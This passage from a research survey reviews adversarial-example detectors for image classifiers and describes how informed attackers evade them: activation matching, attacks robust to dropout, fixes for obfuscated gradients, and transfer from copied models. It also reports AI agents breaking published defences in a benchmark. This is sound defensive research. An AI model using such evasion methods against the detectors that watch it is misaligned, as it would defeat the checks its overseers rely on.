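In *MagNet* (2017), Meng and Chen assume, like Feinman and colleagues, that adversarial examples lie outside the thin region of image space that real images occupy. They train an autoencoder, a network that compresses or filters an image and then rebuilds it, to minimise the reconstruction error $\|x-AE(x)\|_2^2$ on clean images. Because the autoencoder is trained only on clean images, it should rebuild those well and adversarial examples badly.

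MagNet uses the rebuilt image in three ways. One detector flags the input if the reconstruction error $\|x-AE(x)\|$ is too large. Another compares the classifier's probabilities for the original, $p$, with those for the rebuilt image, $q$, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(p,q)=\tfrac12\sum_i p_i\log\frac{p_i}{m_i}+\tfrac12\sum_i q_i\log\frac{q_i}{m_i},\qquad m=\tfrac12(p+q)$$

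MagNet is similar to feature squeezing but uses a learned filter instead of a fixed one. If neither of its detectors flags an image, MagNet passes the rebuilt image to the classifier instead of the original. The detectors are meant to catch large perturbations, and the rebuilding is meant to remove small ones.

Reconstruction error misses small perturbations. Suppose the autoencoder's root-mean-square error on clean images is usually 0.04 but reaches 0.08 on highly textured ones. If an attack changes every pixel value by 16/255, or 0.063, and the autoencoder removes the change completely, the error on a typical image rises to about $\sqrt{0.04^2+0.063^2}\approx 0.07$, still within the clean range. A change of 32/255 raises it to about 0.13. Aldahdooh and colleagues saw a similar jump on CIFAR-10, where the detector caught 3% of fast-gradient images at 16/255 and all of them at 32/255. For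 most other attacks, it flagged adversarial images no more often than clean ones. They tested reconstruction error alone, without the final rebuilding step, so their figures understate what the whole defence can do.

Xu and his co-authors compared MagNet with their own detector, feature squeezing, at equal false positive rates. On MNIST, at a rate of 0.4%, MagNet caught 96% of successful attacks and feature squeezing caught 79%. On CIFAR-10, at 1.3%, MagNet caught 50% and feature squeezing caught 62%. An autoencoder can learn the range of handwritten digits much more easily than the range of colour photographs.

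MagNet's assumption can fail on MNIST too. The two-stage design works well against many attacks that limit $L_2$ distortion, but *On The Utility of Conditional Generation Based Mutual Information* (2018) reports that it is less effective against EAD, which limits $L_1$ distortion, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, even when the attacker does not know about the defence. *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2018) examines this weakness in the default and strengthened versions of MagNet.

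### Normal patterns within and between layers

Network invariant checking assumes that clean images produce regular patterns inside the classifier and that an attack must disturb at least one of them. It checks the activations within each layer and how they lead to the next layer's activations. Its designers found that neither check was effective alone.

In the version that Aldahdooh and colleagues tested, the procedure has three steps:

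1. For each layer, reduce the activations to at most 5,000 principal components and train a one-class support vector machine on them, using clean images only.
2. For each pair of neighbouring layers, work out the class probabilities that each layer's activations imply, and train another one-class machine on the two lists together.
3. Train a final one-class machine on the outputs of all the others, and flag any image that it rejects.

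A one-class support vector machine learns a boundary around a single set of examples. It scores an input $z$ by its similarity $k$ to stored clean examples $z_i$,

$$f(z)=\sum_i\alpha_i\,k(z_i,z)-\rho$$

and rejects it if the score is negative. A setting called $\nu$ caps the share of training examples that may fall outside the boundary. Aldahdooh and colleagues set $\nu$ to 0.1 for the final machine, which explains why NIC flagged about 10% of clean images on every dataset. A smaller value would have lowered the false positive rate, but they did not measure how many attacks NIC would then miss.

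On CIFAR-10, NIC detected every image made by projected gradient descent with a perturbation limit of 8/255, but only 44% of those made by the fast gradient method with the same limit. It detected 52% of images from the saliency-map attack and 49% of rotated and shifted images. Aldahdooh and colleagues suggest that some adversarial images produce activations too close to those of clean images for either of NIC's two checks to detect. They did not tune the one-class support vector machines because it would have taken too long, so better settings might improve detection.

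NIC's results on Tiny-ImageNet are puzzling because it caught 100% of the images from all 21 white-box and black-box attacks, including kinds that it often missed on CIFAR-10. The detector may have responded to some difference in how the experiment prepared clean and attacked images, but Aldahdooh and colleagues do not investigate this. NIC's designers reported good detection on full-sized ImageNet pictures, but the false positive rate was 14.6% for ResNet-50, and the detector increased the running time by up to 28%.

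### Predicting late activations from early ones

Layer regression, the most recent of these clean-only methods, replaces NIC's many models with one small network. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples*, Mumcu and Yilmaz (2024) observe that an attack changes the input slightly but the output greatly. Like Katzir and Elovici, they therefore expect the early layers to look more normal than the late ones. A network trained on clean images to predict late activations from early ones should then make a large error on an adversarial image.

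Their detector joins parts of the activations from a few layers, usually three, into one list $v$. A network $m$ with two hidden layers uses $v$ to predict the activations of the last hidden layer, $a_{n-1}(x)$. It trains on clean images to minimise

$$\ell(x)=\|m(v)-a_{n-1}(x)\|_2^2$$

averaged over the activations. The same quantity is the score for a new image, and the threshold is a chosen percentile of the scores for clean images. Using only the first layer would keep $v$ closest to normal, but predicting late activations from it is very hard. Using a layer near the end makes prediction easy, but the attack has already changed that layer.

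The 2024 paper presents as a theorem that an attack changes the last layer's output more than the first layer's, in $L_\infty$ distance. This cannot hold in general, because the two distances have no common scale. In a ReLU network, multiplying the first layer's weights and biases by 1,000 and dividing the next layer's weights by 1,000 leaves every prediction the same. The change in the first layer's output becomes 1,000 times larger, while a change in the output probabilities can never exceed 1. The extended version, *Universal and Efficient Detection of Adversarial Data* (Mumcu and Yilmaz, 2025), calls the claim a conjecture. It also tests the claim on ResNet-50 after dividing each change by the size of the activations, which removes the problem of scale.

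The measured results support layer regression much more strongly than the theory does. Across six networks and seven attacks, its average area under the ROC curve was 0.99 on ImageNet and 0.97 on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.50 and 0.35 for feature squeezing. EPS-AD, a detector that uses a diffusion model to measure how an image behaves under many small disturbances, also reached about 0.99 on ImageNet in a smaller comparison. It took 3 seconds per image, while layer regression took 0.0004 seconds. That makes layer regression about 7,500 times faster, although the figure in the paper's text is 1.3 million. Layer regression's performance hardly changed as the perturbation limit rose from 4 to 128 on the 0–255 scale, while that of most of the other defences varied greatly.

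The weakest results were for transformers on CIFAR-100, with areas under the ROC curve of 0.87 for projected gradient descent on one network and 0.85 for a transfer-based attack on another. If scores are normally distributed with equal spread, an area of 0.99 means catching about 95% of attacks at a false positive rate of 5%, and an area of 0.87 means catching about 48%. The choice of layers strongly affected the results. For projected gradient descent on the first network, the area was 0.87 with the fifth to seventh attention layers, 0.75 with the eighth, thirteenth and seventeenth, and 0.57 with the last layer alone.

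Mumcu and Yilmaz used adversarial examples to compare design choices for layer regression, so the method's design depends on known attacks even though it trains only on clean images. The same is true of *Feature Squeezing*, which judged combinations of squeezers for each dataset by how many attacks they caught. Both methods still depend much less on known attacks than a supervised detector does, but a defender with no adversarial examples would have to choose these settings without measuring how well they detect attacks.

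Mumcu and Yilmaz also kept only clean test images that the classifier labelled correctly, which made them easier than the images a detector would receive in use. For one ImageNet network, this left 4,257 of 10,000 images. Gorbett and Blanchard found that late activations often look unusual when a network makes an ordinary mistake, so layer regression might raise more false alarms on unfiltered images. Its assumption also fails when an attacker designs the perturbation to keep the prediction error low, which reduced the area under the curve to about 0.80.

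### Moving a detector to another classifier

A detector that reads activations also receives unfamiliar input when its owner replaces the classifier. The new network has different layers, and its units have no natural counterparts in the old one. In *GraphRectify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) tried to keep most of a trained detector and adapt only the part that connects it to the network.

The detector is supervised. It averages the frozen classifier's activations over the image at four depths and converts each result into a list of 128 numbers, called a node. It links the nodes according to how similar they are for that image, updates each node twice using the nodes linked to it, and uses the result to classify the image as clean or adversarial. The adversarial images used for training are generated by projected gradient descent with a perturbation limit of 8/255.

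After a change of classifier, the part that processes the nodes stays fixed. Vashagh and Razavi-Far train new connections from the new network's activations to the nodes, together with a small "rectifier" $R_i$ at each depth. The rectifier compares the new network's node $v_i^t$ with the old network's node $v_i^s$ for the same image and makes a limited correction:

$$\tilde v_i^t = v_i^t + 0.1\tanh\big(R_i([v_i^t,v_i^s])\big)$$

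$\tanh$ lies between −1 and 1, so no number in the node can change by more than 0.1. The old network serves as a reference point, but the detector receives only the corrected nodes.

The experiments covered CIFAR-10, SVHN and STL-10. They included moves between two sizes of ResNet and from a ResNet to MobileNetV2, a compact network with a different design. The test attacks were designed to fool both the classifier and the detector. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, averaged over datasets, attacks and amounts of adaptation data.

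| Detector on the new network | Average area |
|---|---|
| Old detector, no adaptation | 0.299 |
| New detector trained from scratch | 0.840 |
| Old detector with new connections, no rectifier | 0.819 |
| Old detector with a rectifier that cannot see the old network | 0.819 |
| GraphRectify | 0.877 |

Without adaptation, the old detector usually ranked adversarial images as less suspicious than clean ones. Vashagh and Razavi-Far attribute this to the mismatch between the networks' activations. The attack probably contributes too, since it is designed to lower the detector's score, which is easy to do when the detector has no useful signal.

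The gain over training from scratch required both the rectifier and the old network's nodes. It was largest on SVHN (0.938 against 0.819) and for the move to MobileNetV2 (0.850 against 0.781). With only 1% of the new training data, however, training from scratch did better on average (0.789 against 0.764). On STL-10, which has far fewer labelled images, training from scratch stayed ahead until a quarter of the data was available.

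The comparison somewhat favours GraphRectify. On CIFAR-10, the detector trained from scratch saw at most 12,800 images (5 epochs of up to 20 batches of 128), even when the full training set of 42,000 was available. GraphRectify had the same budget for adaptation, but the part it reused had already trained for 10 epochs on the old network. A longer run from scratch might close some of the gap. The difference was also modest at the default threshold, where GraphRectify was correct 70.8% of the time and the detector trained from scratch 66.5%. Vashagh and Razavi-Far do not report false positive rates.

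GraphRectify runs both the old and the new network on every image, so the old classifier must be kept after it is replaced. Adaptation also requires fresh adversarial examples made on the new network. Those examples and all four test attacks had the same $L_\infty$ limit of 8/255, so the experiments do not show whether the transferred detector would recognise the $L_1$ attacks that defeated NSS. All the networks tested were convolutional, and all the images were 32 by 32 pixels.

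## Tests against attackers who know about the detector

The designers of most early detectors tested them only against attackers who did not know about the detector. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner got past all ten designs in the first seven papers that proposed detectors. Other researchers have since had similar results with newer defences, including many whose designers had already tried to break them.

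### Ten detectors and one strong attack

Three of the ten detectors train a classifier to recognise adversarial images. Grosse and colleagues add an extra class to the classifier, Gong and colleagues train a separate network, and Metzen and colleagues train a network on the classifier's activations. Three others use principal component analysis. Hendrycks and Gimpel apply it to pixels, Li and Li apply it to activations, and Arjun Bhagoji and colleagues give the classifier only an image's leading components. Two compare images with a collection of clean ones, using Grosse and colleagues' maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) test or Feinman and colleagues' kernel density. The last two check whether a prediction survives a disturbance. Feinman and colleagues use dropout, and Li and Li blur the image.

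Carlini and Wagner could not get the code for seven of these detectors, even on request, so they rebuilt them. They used their own $L_2$ attack throughout, always with a chosen target class. They also trained several of the supervised detectors on examples from this attack, which favours those detectors.

An attacker with full access looks for the smallest change that satisfies two conditions:

$$\min_{x'}\ \|x'-x\|_2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad C(x')=t \ \text{ and }\ D(x')=\text{clean}$$

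Here $C$ is the classifier, $t$ the target class and $D$ the detector. An attacker who doesn't know about the detector tries to meet only the first condition. The detector is also a function of the pixels, often another neural network, so the kind of search that fools the classifier can in principle satisfy both conditions. Adding the second condition can't reduce the smallest change that works, and a good detector would make that change much larger. Carlini and Wagner therefore measured how much distortion each detector added. Without a detector, the attack needed an average distortion of 2.05 on MNIST.

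| Detector | Unaware attacker | Attacker with full access |
|---|---|---|
| Extra class | MNIST: 98.5% caught | MNIST: distortion 2.26; CIFAR-10: under 5% more than without it |
| Separate network | MNIST: 98% caught | MNIST: 2.31; CIFAR-10: under 5% more |
| Metzen and colleagues | CIFAR-10: 81% caught, 28% false positives | CIFAR-10: 0.227, against 0.169 without it |
| Principal components of pixels | works on MNIST, not on CIFAR-10 | evaded |
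| Leading components only | not tested | easier to fool than an ordinary convolutional network |
| Principal components of activations | first stage, MNIST: 62% caught, 37% false positives; CIFAR-10: 56% and 40% | not needed |
| MMD test | no detection with 100 digits or 10,000 CIFAR-10 images | not needed |
| Kernel density | works on MNIST, not on CIFAR-10 | MNIST: 3.81 |
| Dropout uncertainty | MNIST: 75% caught; CIFAR-10: 95% | MNIST: 3.68; CIFAR-10: 1.1, about five times more |
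| Blurring | MNIST: undid 80% of attacks | no increase |

A detector could catch unaware attackers well and still be easy to evade. On MNIST, the extra class caught nearly every attack by an unaware attacker, but it raised the distortion an informed attacker needed by only 10%. On CIFAR-10, the extra class and the separate network both did poorly even against unaware attackers, since catching 70% of attacks meant also flagging 40% of clean images.

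Metzen and colleagues' detector caught 99% of images from the fast gradient sign and saliency-map attacks, but only 81% from the stronger attack, with many false alarms. If 1 input in 1,000 were adversarial, about one alarm in 350 would be genuine. Carlini and Wagner found the detector difficult to train, so a better-trained version might have done somewhat better. Evading it took a third more distortion, but the total of 0.227, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, would change each value by only about 1 step out of 255.

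Carlini and Wagner report that Li and Li's full cascade wrongly flagged 92% of clean MNIST images and 98% of clean CIFAR-10 images. These rates may not apply to the original design, because Carlini and Wagner describe a cascade that rejects an image if any stage does, whereas Li and Li's version flags an image only if every stage passes it on as suspicious. The first stage's weak results don't depend on this difference.

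Blurring failed because averaging each 3-by-3 block of pixels is the same operation as a convolutional layer with fixed weights. A classifier that blurs its input is therefore a slightly deeper network, and attacking it requires no more distortion than attacking the original.

### Signals that existed only in handwritten digits

Hendrycks and Gimpel's pixel-based detector had given almost perfect results on MNIST. Carlini and Wagner confirmed that it caught their standard attack there, then looked for the cause. The makers of MNIST centred each digit on a larger blank grid, so the pixels near the border are almost always exactly black. The last 74 of the 784 principal components, which consist almost entirely of border pixels, contribute less than $10^{-30}$ of the variance in the training images.

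Hendrycks and Gimpel's score uses 85 components, including these 74. It divides each component by its usual spread, so an attack that makes one border pixel slightly grey produces an enormous value. This explains gaps of more than 10 billion standard deviations between clean and adversarial digits. The difference the detector found was real, but it came from how the dataset was prepared. CIFAR-10 images have no blank border, and their late components looked the same in clean and adversarial versions.

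The design of Bhagoji and colleagues tests more generally whether attacks depend on rarely used directions. If they do, a classifier that ignores the late principal components should be much harder to fool. Carlini and Wagner trained 26 simple networks on between 9 and 784 components. The network with 25 components was nearly three times as hard to fool as the one with all 784, but it was still easier to fool than almost any ordinary convolutional network. Removing the late components from the input of a convolutional network made the network no harder to fool.

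This is evidence against the most hopeful reading of Tanay and Griffin's tilted-boundary account, that an attacker who avoids unusual directions has to make much larger changes. It does not refute the account, because real images may lie on a curved surface rather than fill a flat set of directions. An altered image could then keep to the leading components and still lie off that surface.

Kernel density also worked only on MNIST, where evading it took nearly twice the distortion, enough for people to begin to notice. On CIFAR-10, 80% of the adversarial images had a higher density than the originals, so they looked more typical of their predicted class than the originals did of theirs. Feinman and colleagues had found the opposite with the $L_0$ version of the same attack, which lowered the density of 92% of images. The two tests used different classifiers as well as different versions of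 the attack, but the reversal shows that the score does not measure a fixed property of adversarial images.

### The one detector that held up partly

Dropout uncertainty was the hardest of the ten detectors to evade. Carlini and Wagner's first attempt with full access failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the images. They traced the failure to their own search, because the uncertainty score depends on the network's output probabilities, which don't give a search a steady gradient to follow. They then looked for images that many versions of the network, each with random units dropped, would misclassify in the same way. These images evaded the detector 98% of the time. If Carlini and Wagner had stopped after the first attempt, they could have reported that the detector resisted an informed attacker.

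Even the successful attack needed a distortion of 1.1 on CIFAR-10, about five times the usual amount. Spread evenly, that is about 5 steps out of 255 per value, which Carlini and Wagner judged imperceptible. They explained the increase by noting that an image that fools many thinned networks at once is much like one that transfers to a network the attacker has never seen. On CIFAR-10, such transferable images needed about four times the distortion of ordinary ones. They called dropout the only one of the ten detectors they had not completely broken, and randomisation the most promising direction for later work.

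They also drew up rules for anyone proposing a detector:

- Test it with strong iterative attacks. The fast gradient sign and saliency-map attacks are acceptable as a first check but not as the only one.
- Show that an attacker who knows the detector fails to evade it.
- Report true and false positive rates instead of accuracy alone.
- Use more than MNIST.
- Release the code.

Carlini and Wagner conclude that no known property intrinsically separates adversarial images from ordinary ones. Their experiments support this for the properties used by the ten detectors they tested, but don't rule out a property that nobody had proposed.

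### Searches that get stuck

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Eight were claimed to resist attackers with full access, and the ninth was a detector that had been tested against such an attacker. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that adversarial examples still existed but the attacker had no useful gradient to follow to find them. This can happen because a step in the computation has no gradient, because the defence is random, or because the computation is so deep that the gradient vanishes or explodes. Athalye and colleagues got past six of the seven completely and one partly. The other two defences both used adversarial training.

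One of the seven was the local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) detector of Ma and colleagues. They had attacked it themselves by adding the LID score to the attacker's objective, but their attack never succeeded, even with no limit on distortion. Such an attack can always succeed in principle, for example by turning the picture into a different clean picture, so the 0% success rate showed that the search was stuck. Athalye and colleagues found that it got stuck because the LID score depends on distances to an image's nearest neighbours, which change as the attack alters the image. The gradient reflects only the current neighbours, so it points in an unhelpful direction.

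An attack that ignored the detector was enough to defeat it. The attack produced images that the classifier misclassified with high confidence. Within an $L_\infty$ limit of 0.015, or about 4/255, it reduced the classifier's accuracy to 2%. The detector flagged 3% of these adversarial images and 2% of unaltered ones.

Ma and colleagues had reported an area under the ROC curve of 0.998 for one high-confidence attack on CIFAR-10, using a detector trained on the same attack. Athalye and colleagues used detectors trained on the Carlini-Wagner $L_2$ attack and the fast gradient sign method, and this mismatch between training and test attacks probably explains part of the failure. Ma and colleagues also told them that LID was meant as a way to study adversarial examples, not as a defence. Still, the result casts doubt on whether a high LID is a basic feature of adversarial images rather than a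 by-product of particular attacks.

Athalye and colleagues list signs that an attack's search for adversarial examples has got stuck. A one-step attack may do better than an iterative one, or an attacker without access to the model may do better than one with it. Random guessing may find adversarial examples that a gradient-based search misses. The success rate may stop rising as the distortion limit grows, or never reach 100% even with no limit. Readers can often check published detectors for these signs using only the reported results.

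### Defences whose designers had tried to break them

By 2020 nearly all new defences came with a test against an adaptive attacker, compared with about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined thirteen defences from leading conferences to see whether these tests had become good enough. Its attacks reduced the robustness of all thirteen to well below what the designers had reported. Twelve of the thirteen design teams replied and confirmed the results.

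Several of the thirteen defenses include detectors. *The Odds are Odd*, by Kevin Roth and colleagues, adds random noise to an image and checks how much the logits change. The team expected noise to disturb adversarial images more than clean ones, and reported catching 71.4% of attacks on CIFAR-10 with perturbations limited to 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues point out that standard attacks go to one of two extremes. The Carlini-Wagner attack stops just past the decision boundary, while projected gradient descent continues until the classifier is abnormally confident in a wrong answer. The detector had learned to recognize both extremes, but an attacker can avoid them.

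One attack looked for an image whose logits matched those of a real picture from another class. This alone cut the detection rate to 17%, or 10% for a version with several kinds of noise. When the match also had to hold under noise, the detector caught none of the adversarial images, though it still flagged some clean ones.

The idea applies to any detector that reads activations. Let $\phi(x)$ be the activations that the detector reads, and let $x_t$ be a clean image of the target class. If an attacker finds an altered image $x'$ with

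$$\phi(x') \approx \phi(x_t)$$

then any smooth score computed from $\phi$ alone is about the same for both images. It makes no difference whether the score is a density, a distance or the output of a neural network. The detector can work only if such a match is hard to reach with a small change to the pixels. In ordinary classifiers it was easy. Tramèr and colleagues note that other researchers had found it hard in adversarially trained networks, so they left open how well the noise test would work with one of those.

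Shengyuan Hu and colleagues anticipated the problem with confident attacks in *Turning a Weakness into a Strength* (2019). Their detector accepts an image only if its prediction is stable under noise and the image is close enough to a decision boundary that an attack on it would succeed quickly. Adversarial images from standard attacks usually fail one of these tests. Hu and colleagues' own adaptive attack, which tried to satisfy four objectives at once, did poorly. Tramèr and colleagues used a simpler search for images far enough from a boundary to be stable under noise but close enough to pass the second test. This attack reduced accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and under 1% on ImageNet without triggering the detector.

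Tramèr and colleagues were most impressed by a defence from Xuwang Yin and colleagues, who trained one detector per class on adversarial images made against that detector. They expected it to survive, but they found a flaw in how it had been tested. The designers' attack tried to fool the detectors for every wrong class, when it only had to fool the one for the predicted class. An attack without this unnecessary requirement lowered robust accuracy, at a 5% false positive rate, from 30% to 11% for one version of the defence and from 55% to 37% for another. Searching longer then reduced accuracy by only about one more point.

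These detectors therefore kept some resistance. But 37% was below what ordinary adversarial training achieved alone, so the more complicated design offered no benefit.

None of the thirteen attacks needed new techniques. In most cases the defence's designers had tested it with an attack that had worked on an earlier defence, or with one that combined so many objectives that the search could not satisfy any of them. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that an evaluator has to design a new attack for each defence and should keep it as simple as possible.

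### A detector from November 2026

Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, follow much of this advice. They keep a classifier fixed and train a second network, the verifier, which starts as a copy of it. During training, the verifier sees adversarial images designed to fool the current versions of both networks, and it learns to give them their original labels. If the classifier assigns an image to class $\hat y$ and the verifier gives that class a probability of $p_v(\hat y \mid x)$, the score is

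$$A(x) = 1 - p_v(\hat y \mid x)$$

The system rejects an image if this score is higher than 95% of the scores for clean images with the same predicted class. Metzen and colleagues had already trained a detector against a changing attack, but their detector only labeled images as clean or adversarial, while the verifier has to recover the correct class.

The attackers in each test had full access to both networks, and Vashagh and Razavi-Far kept 1,000 images that had fooled the classifier. The table gives results for projected gradient descent with an $L_\infty$ limit of 8/255 and for a Carlini-Wagner-style attack with an $L_2$ limit of 3.0. The last column shows the share of successful attacks that the system accepted at its normal threshold.

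| Dataset | Attack | Area under ROC curve | Caught at 1% false positives | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | $L_\infty$ | 0.79 | 22% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10 | $L_2$ | 0.65 | 1% | 96% |
| SVHN | $L_\infty$ | 0.81 | 25% | 57% |
| SVHN | $L_2$ | 0.72 | 2% | 95% |
| STL-10 | $L_\infty$ | 0.80 | 29% | 51% |
| STL-10 | $L_2$ | 0.88 | 47% | 38% |

More than half of the $L_\infty$ attacks evaded the detector, but the alternatives did far worse. Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked four other detectors in the same way, targeting each one's own score. A logistic regression on the classifier's activations accepted between 98% and 100% of the attacks, and a simplified Mahalanobis detector accepted between 97% and 100%. Closely related detectors score above 0.9 against attackers who don't know about them.

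Nearly all of the improvement comes from training against attacks that target the verifier. In a single comparison on CIFAR-10, removing that training lowered the area under the curve from 0.82 to 0.01, and the verifier accepted 99.8% of attacks. The paper's other main idea is to make the training images harder by using "activation signatures", patterns that distinguish real members of a class from adversarial images aimed at it. This raised the verifier's accuracy on clean images but made detection slightly worse.

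Under the $L_2$ attacks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the verifier was less likely to flag an adversarial image than a clean one at the 5% threshold. The size of the attack may be part of the reason, since the $L_2$ limit of 3.0 allows a perturbation 1.7 times as long as the longest one possible under the $L_\infty$ limit. Image size could also explain why the verifier did better on STL-10. STL-10 photographs are originally 96 by 96 pixels, and if Vashagh and Razavi-Far used them at that size, the same $L_2$ limit allows only a third as much change per pixel value as on CIFAR-10.

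They also tried two other $L_\infty$ attacks that they had not used in training, and got almost identical results. They suggest that the verifier has learned something common to different attacks. However, all three attacks follow the gradient of much the same objective within the same perturbation limit. Tramèr and colleagues had warned in 2020 that when one of several similar attacks fails, the others probably will too. A different kind of attack would be a better test, such as one that searches for adversarial images whose activations in both networks match those of clean images.

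The experiments also leave out large photographs and attackers who know the method but don't have the verifier itself. The second omission matters in practice because an owner could keep the verifier secret, which might lower acceptance rates.

### Automated attacks on published defences

Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that no automated tool could evaluate defences comprehensively, because each defence needs its own attack. AI agents that read and write code have since begun to do part of this work. In *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues gave agents the code of published image defences and asked them to produce adversarial images within a fixed distortion limit. The defences included detectors, adversarially trained classifiers and methods that clean the image before classifying it.

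By July 2025, a combination of the best agents had broken 37% of the defences in researchers' original code and 87% of a set that other researchers had rewritten as simple exercises. The best single model named in the results, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, broke 30% of the defences in original code and 79% of the exercises. An older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, broke 13% and 75%. The newer model was therefore better mainly at handling real research software.

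An earlier version of the study, by Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), covered 51 implementations from 46 papers. It counted a defence as broken if its accuracy under attack fell below half its accuracy on clean images. The best agent at the time broke 11 of the 51. In 20 of its 40 failures, it never got the defence's code working in a usable form. None of the models broke any of the 16 defences written for an obsolete version of the programming library TensorFlow. Such failures don't show that a defence is robust. The attempts cost between about $0.50 and $4 per defence, depending on the model.

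Carlini and colleagues caution that they may have run some defences with poor settings, so a successful attack in the benchmark doesn't necessarily mean the original defence is broken. AI agents have become much better at long programming tasks since mid-2025, so the reported success rates are probably well below what current agents could achieve.

### Attackers without access to the detector

Defenders can reply that most of these attackers had more access than a real one would. Metzen and colleagues pointed out that a company can keep its detector's weights secret and return only the classifier's answer. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) asks whether defences that fail against attackers with full access might still work against an adaptive attacker who can't see inside them.

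Carlini and Wagner tested this for five of the ten detectors, all on MNIST. The attacker built a copy of whatever was secret, made images that fooled the copy, and relied on them to fool the original too. Gong and colleagues' separate network gave the same results as the extra class, so the table has one row for both.

| Detector | What the attacker lacked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Extra class, separate network | classifier, detector and the defender's training images | 98% success at distortion 5.3, against 5.1 with no detector |
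| Metzen and colleagues | detector and its training images | 84% success, or 98% with 28% more distortion |
| Kernel density | 95% of the training images | same success and distortion as with full access |
| Dropout uncertainty | the defender's network | 90% success, or 98% with 15% more distortion |

Secrecy made the first attack harder, since an attacker with full access needed a distortion of only 2.26. Almost all of the difference came from hiding the classifier. Transferring an attack to a secret classifier with no detector already took a distortion of 5.1, and the detector added 4% to that. Hiding the detector of Metzen and colleagues helped a little more, and hiding most of the kernel density detector's training images did not help at all.

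These tests favour the attacker in that the copies had the same design as the originals, the attacker had plenty of similar training data except in the density test, and the distortion had no fixed limit. Carlini and Wagner thought that people would begin to notice distortion at 3.81 on MNIST, so an attack that needs 5.3 is probably visible. Tramèr and colleagues also warn that transfer is often weak, and that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time. An attacker with a poor copy and a strict limit on distortion could do much worse than those in the table. The results still weaken the defenders' argument, because they show that keeping a detector secret adds little when the attacker knows its design and can find similar data.

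Athalye and colleagues think a realistic test should at least let the attacker know the network's design and how its owner trained it, and submit inputs to it. They also argue that a defence is no more robust if it only makes an attack take ten seconds instead of one. This is reasonable, since computing time is cheap and the automated attacks cost little to run. But a defence that forces larger distortions or more failed attempts can still help, because a person may notice the distortions and the system's owner may react to the failures.

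If a detector misses 57% of attacks, as the verifier did on CIFAR-10, and attempts succeed independently, an attacker with five tries has a 98.5% chance of getting at least one image through. If the owner blocks each attacker after the first alarm, 43% of attackers never get an image through. The same detector could therefore be nearly worthless for an anonymous upload service but quite useful for a service that can close attackers' accounts.

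There is some evidence from other AI systems that a defense can work by making attacks harder. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that developers have made the safeguards of the most advanced AI models much harder to get past, although both experts and automated attacks can still do it. Those safeguards are not image detectors, and their owners can keep updating them. For image detectors, the measured increase in the distortion an attacker needed was usually small, at about 10% for the extra class on MNIST and 34% for Metzen and colleagues' detector on CIFAR-10. Of the ten detectors, dropout uncertainty best supports the defenders' argument, with a fivefold increase on CIFAR-10.

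## Why reliable detection would give robust classification

Breaking one detector does not prove that the next one will fail, but Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved a general link between detecting altered images and labelling them correctly. Anyone with a reliable detector for perturbations up to a given size could use it to build a classifier that labels images correctly under perturbations up to half that size, although this classifier might take far too long to run. Most designers had assumed that detection was easier than correct labelling, and Grosse and colleagues had a general argument, based on distributions, that detection should work.

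### From a detector to a classifier

Treat the original classifier and its detector as one system $f$, which either labels an image or rejects it. Let $d$ be a measure of distance such as $L_2$ or $L_\infty$. The system is robust at distance $e$ on a clean image $x$ of class $y$ if it meets two conditions:

- It accepts $x$ and labels it $y$.
- It gives every image within distance $e$ of $x$ the label $y$ or rejects it.

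The requirement to accept the clean image excludes a system that simply rejects everything.

Now suppose an attacker moves $x$ by at most $e/2$ and submits the result, $\hat x$. Tramèr's new classifier, $g$, has to label every image. It works as follows:

1. Run $f$ on $\hat x$. If $f$ accepts it, output the label that $f$ gives.
2. If $f$ rejects $\hat x$, search the images within $e/2$ of $\hat x$ for any image $x'$ that $f$ accepts, and output the label that $f$ gives to $x'$.
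3. If there is no such image, guess.

If $f$ accepts $\hat x$, the label is right, because $\hat x$ lies within $e$ of the clean image. If $f$ rejects $\hat x$, the search can't come up empty, because the clean image itself lies within $e/2$ of $\hat x$ and $f$ accepts it. The search may find some other accepted image first, but the triangle inequality limits how far that image can be from the clean one:

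$$d(x,x') \le d(x,\hat x)+d(\hat x,x') \le \tfrac{e}{2}+\tfrac{e}{2} = e$$

Since $f$ is robust at distance $e$, it must also label $x'$ as $y$. So $g$ returns the correct label without guessing.

The argument applies to each image separately, so if $f$ is robust at 8/255 on 90% of images, $g$ has robust accuracy of at least 90% at 4/255. $g$ is also at least as accurate as $f$ on clean images, because it outputs $f$'s label whenever $f$ gives one.

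The limit has to be halved because the search must go as far as the attacker could have moved the image. If the attacker could move it by 6/255, the search would need a radius of 6/255 to be sure of reaching the clean image. It could then also reach images 12/255 from the clean one, where a detector robust only up to 8/255 may accept a wrong label.

Error-correcting codes have the same property. Suppose a sender repeats every bit three times, so that each bit is sent as 000 or 111. The receiver can detect up to two flipped bits, because it takes three flips to turn one valid message into the other. It can correct only one flipped bit, by choosing the nearer valid message.

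Tramèr also proved the converse. Given a classifier that is robust at distance $e/2$, a detector can check every image within $e/2$ of the input and reject the input unless they all get the same label. If an attacker moves a clean image by up to $e$ and the detector accepts the result with a wrong label, the image halfway between the two is within $e/2$ of both. Because the detector accepted the altered image, the classifier must give the halfway image the same wrong label, which contradicts its robustness on the clean image. However, this detector also rejects clean images on which the classifier isn't robust. Tramèr states the result for any measure of distance, but the proof needs a halfway image, which may not exist under $L_0$. That distance counts changed pixels, so there is no image halfway between two that differ in a single pixel.

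### What the search would cost

With a limit of 4/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to nine levels, so there are about $10^{2931}$ images to check. A gradient search would be much faster, but it could get stuck before it found an accepted image.

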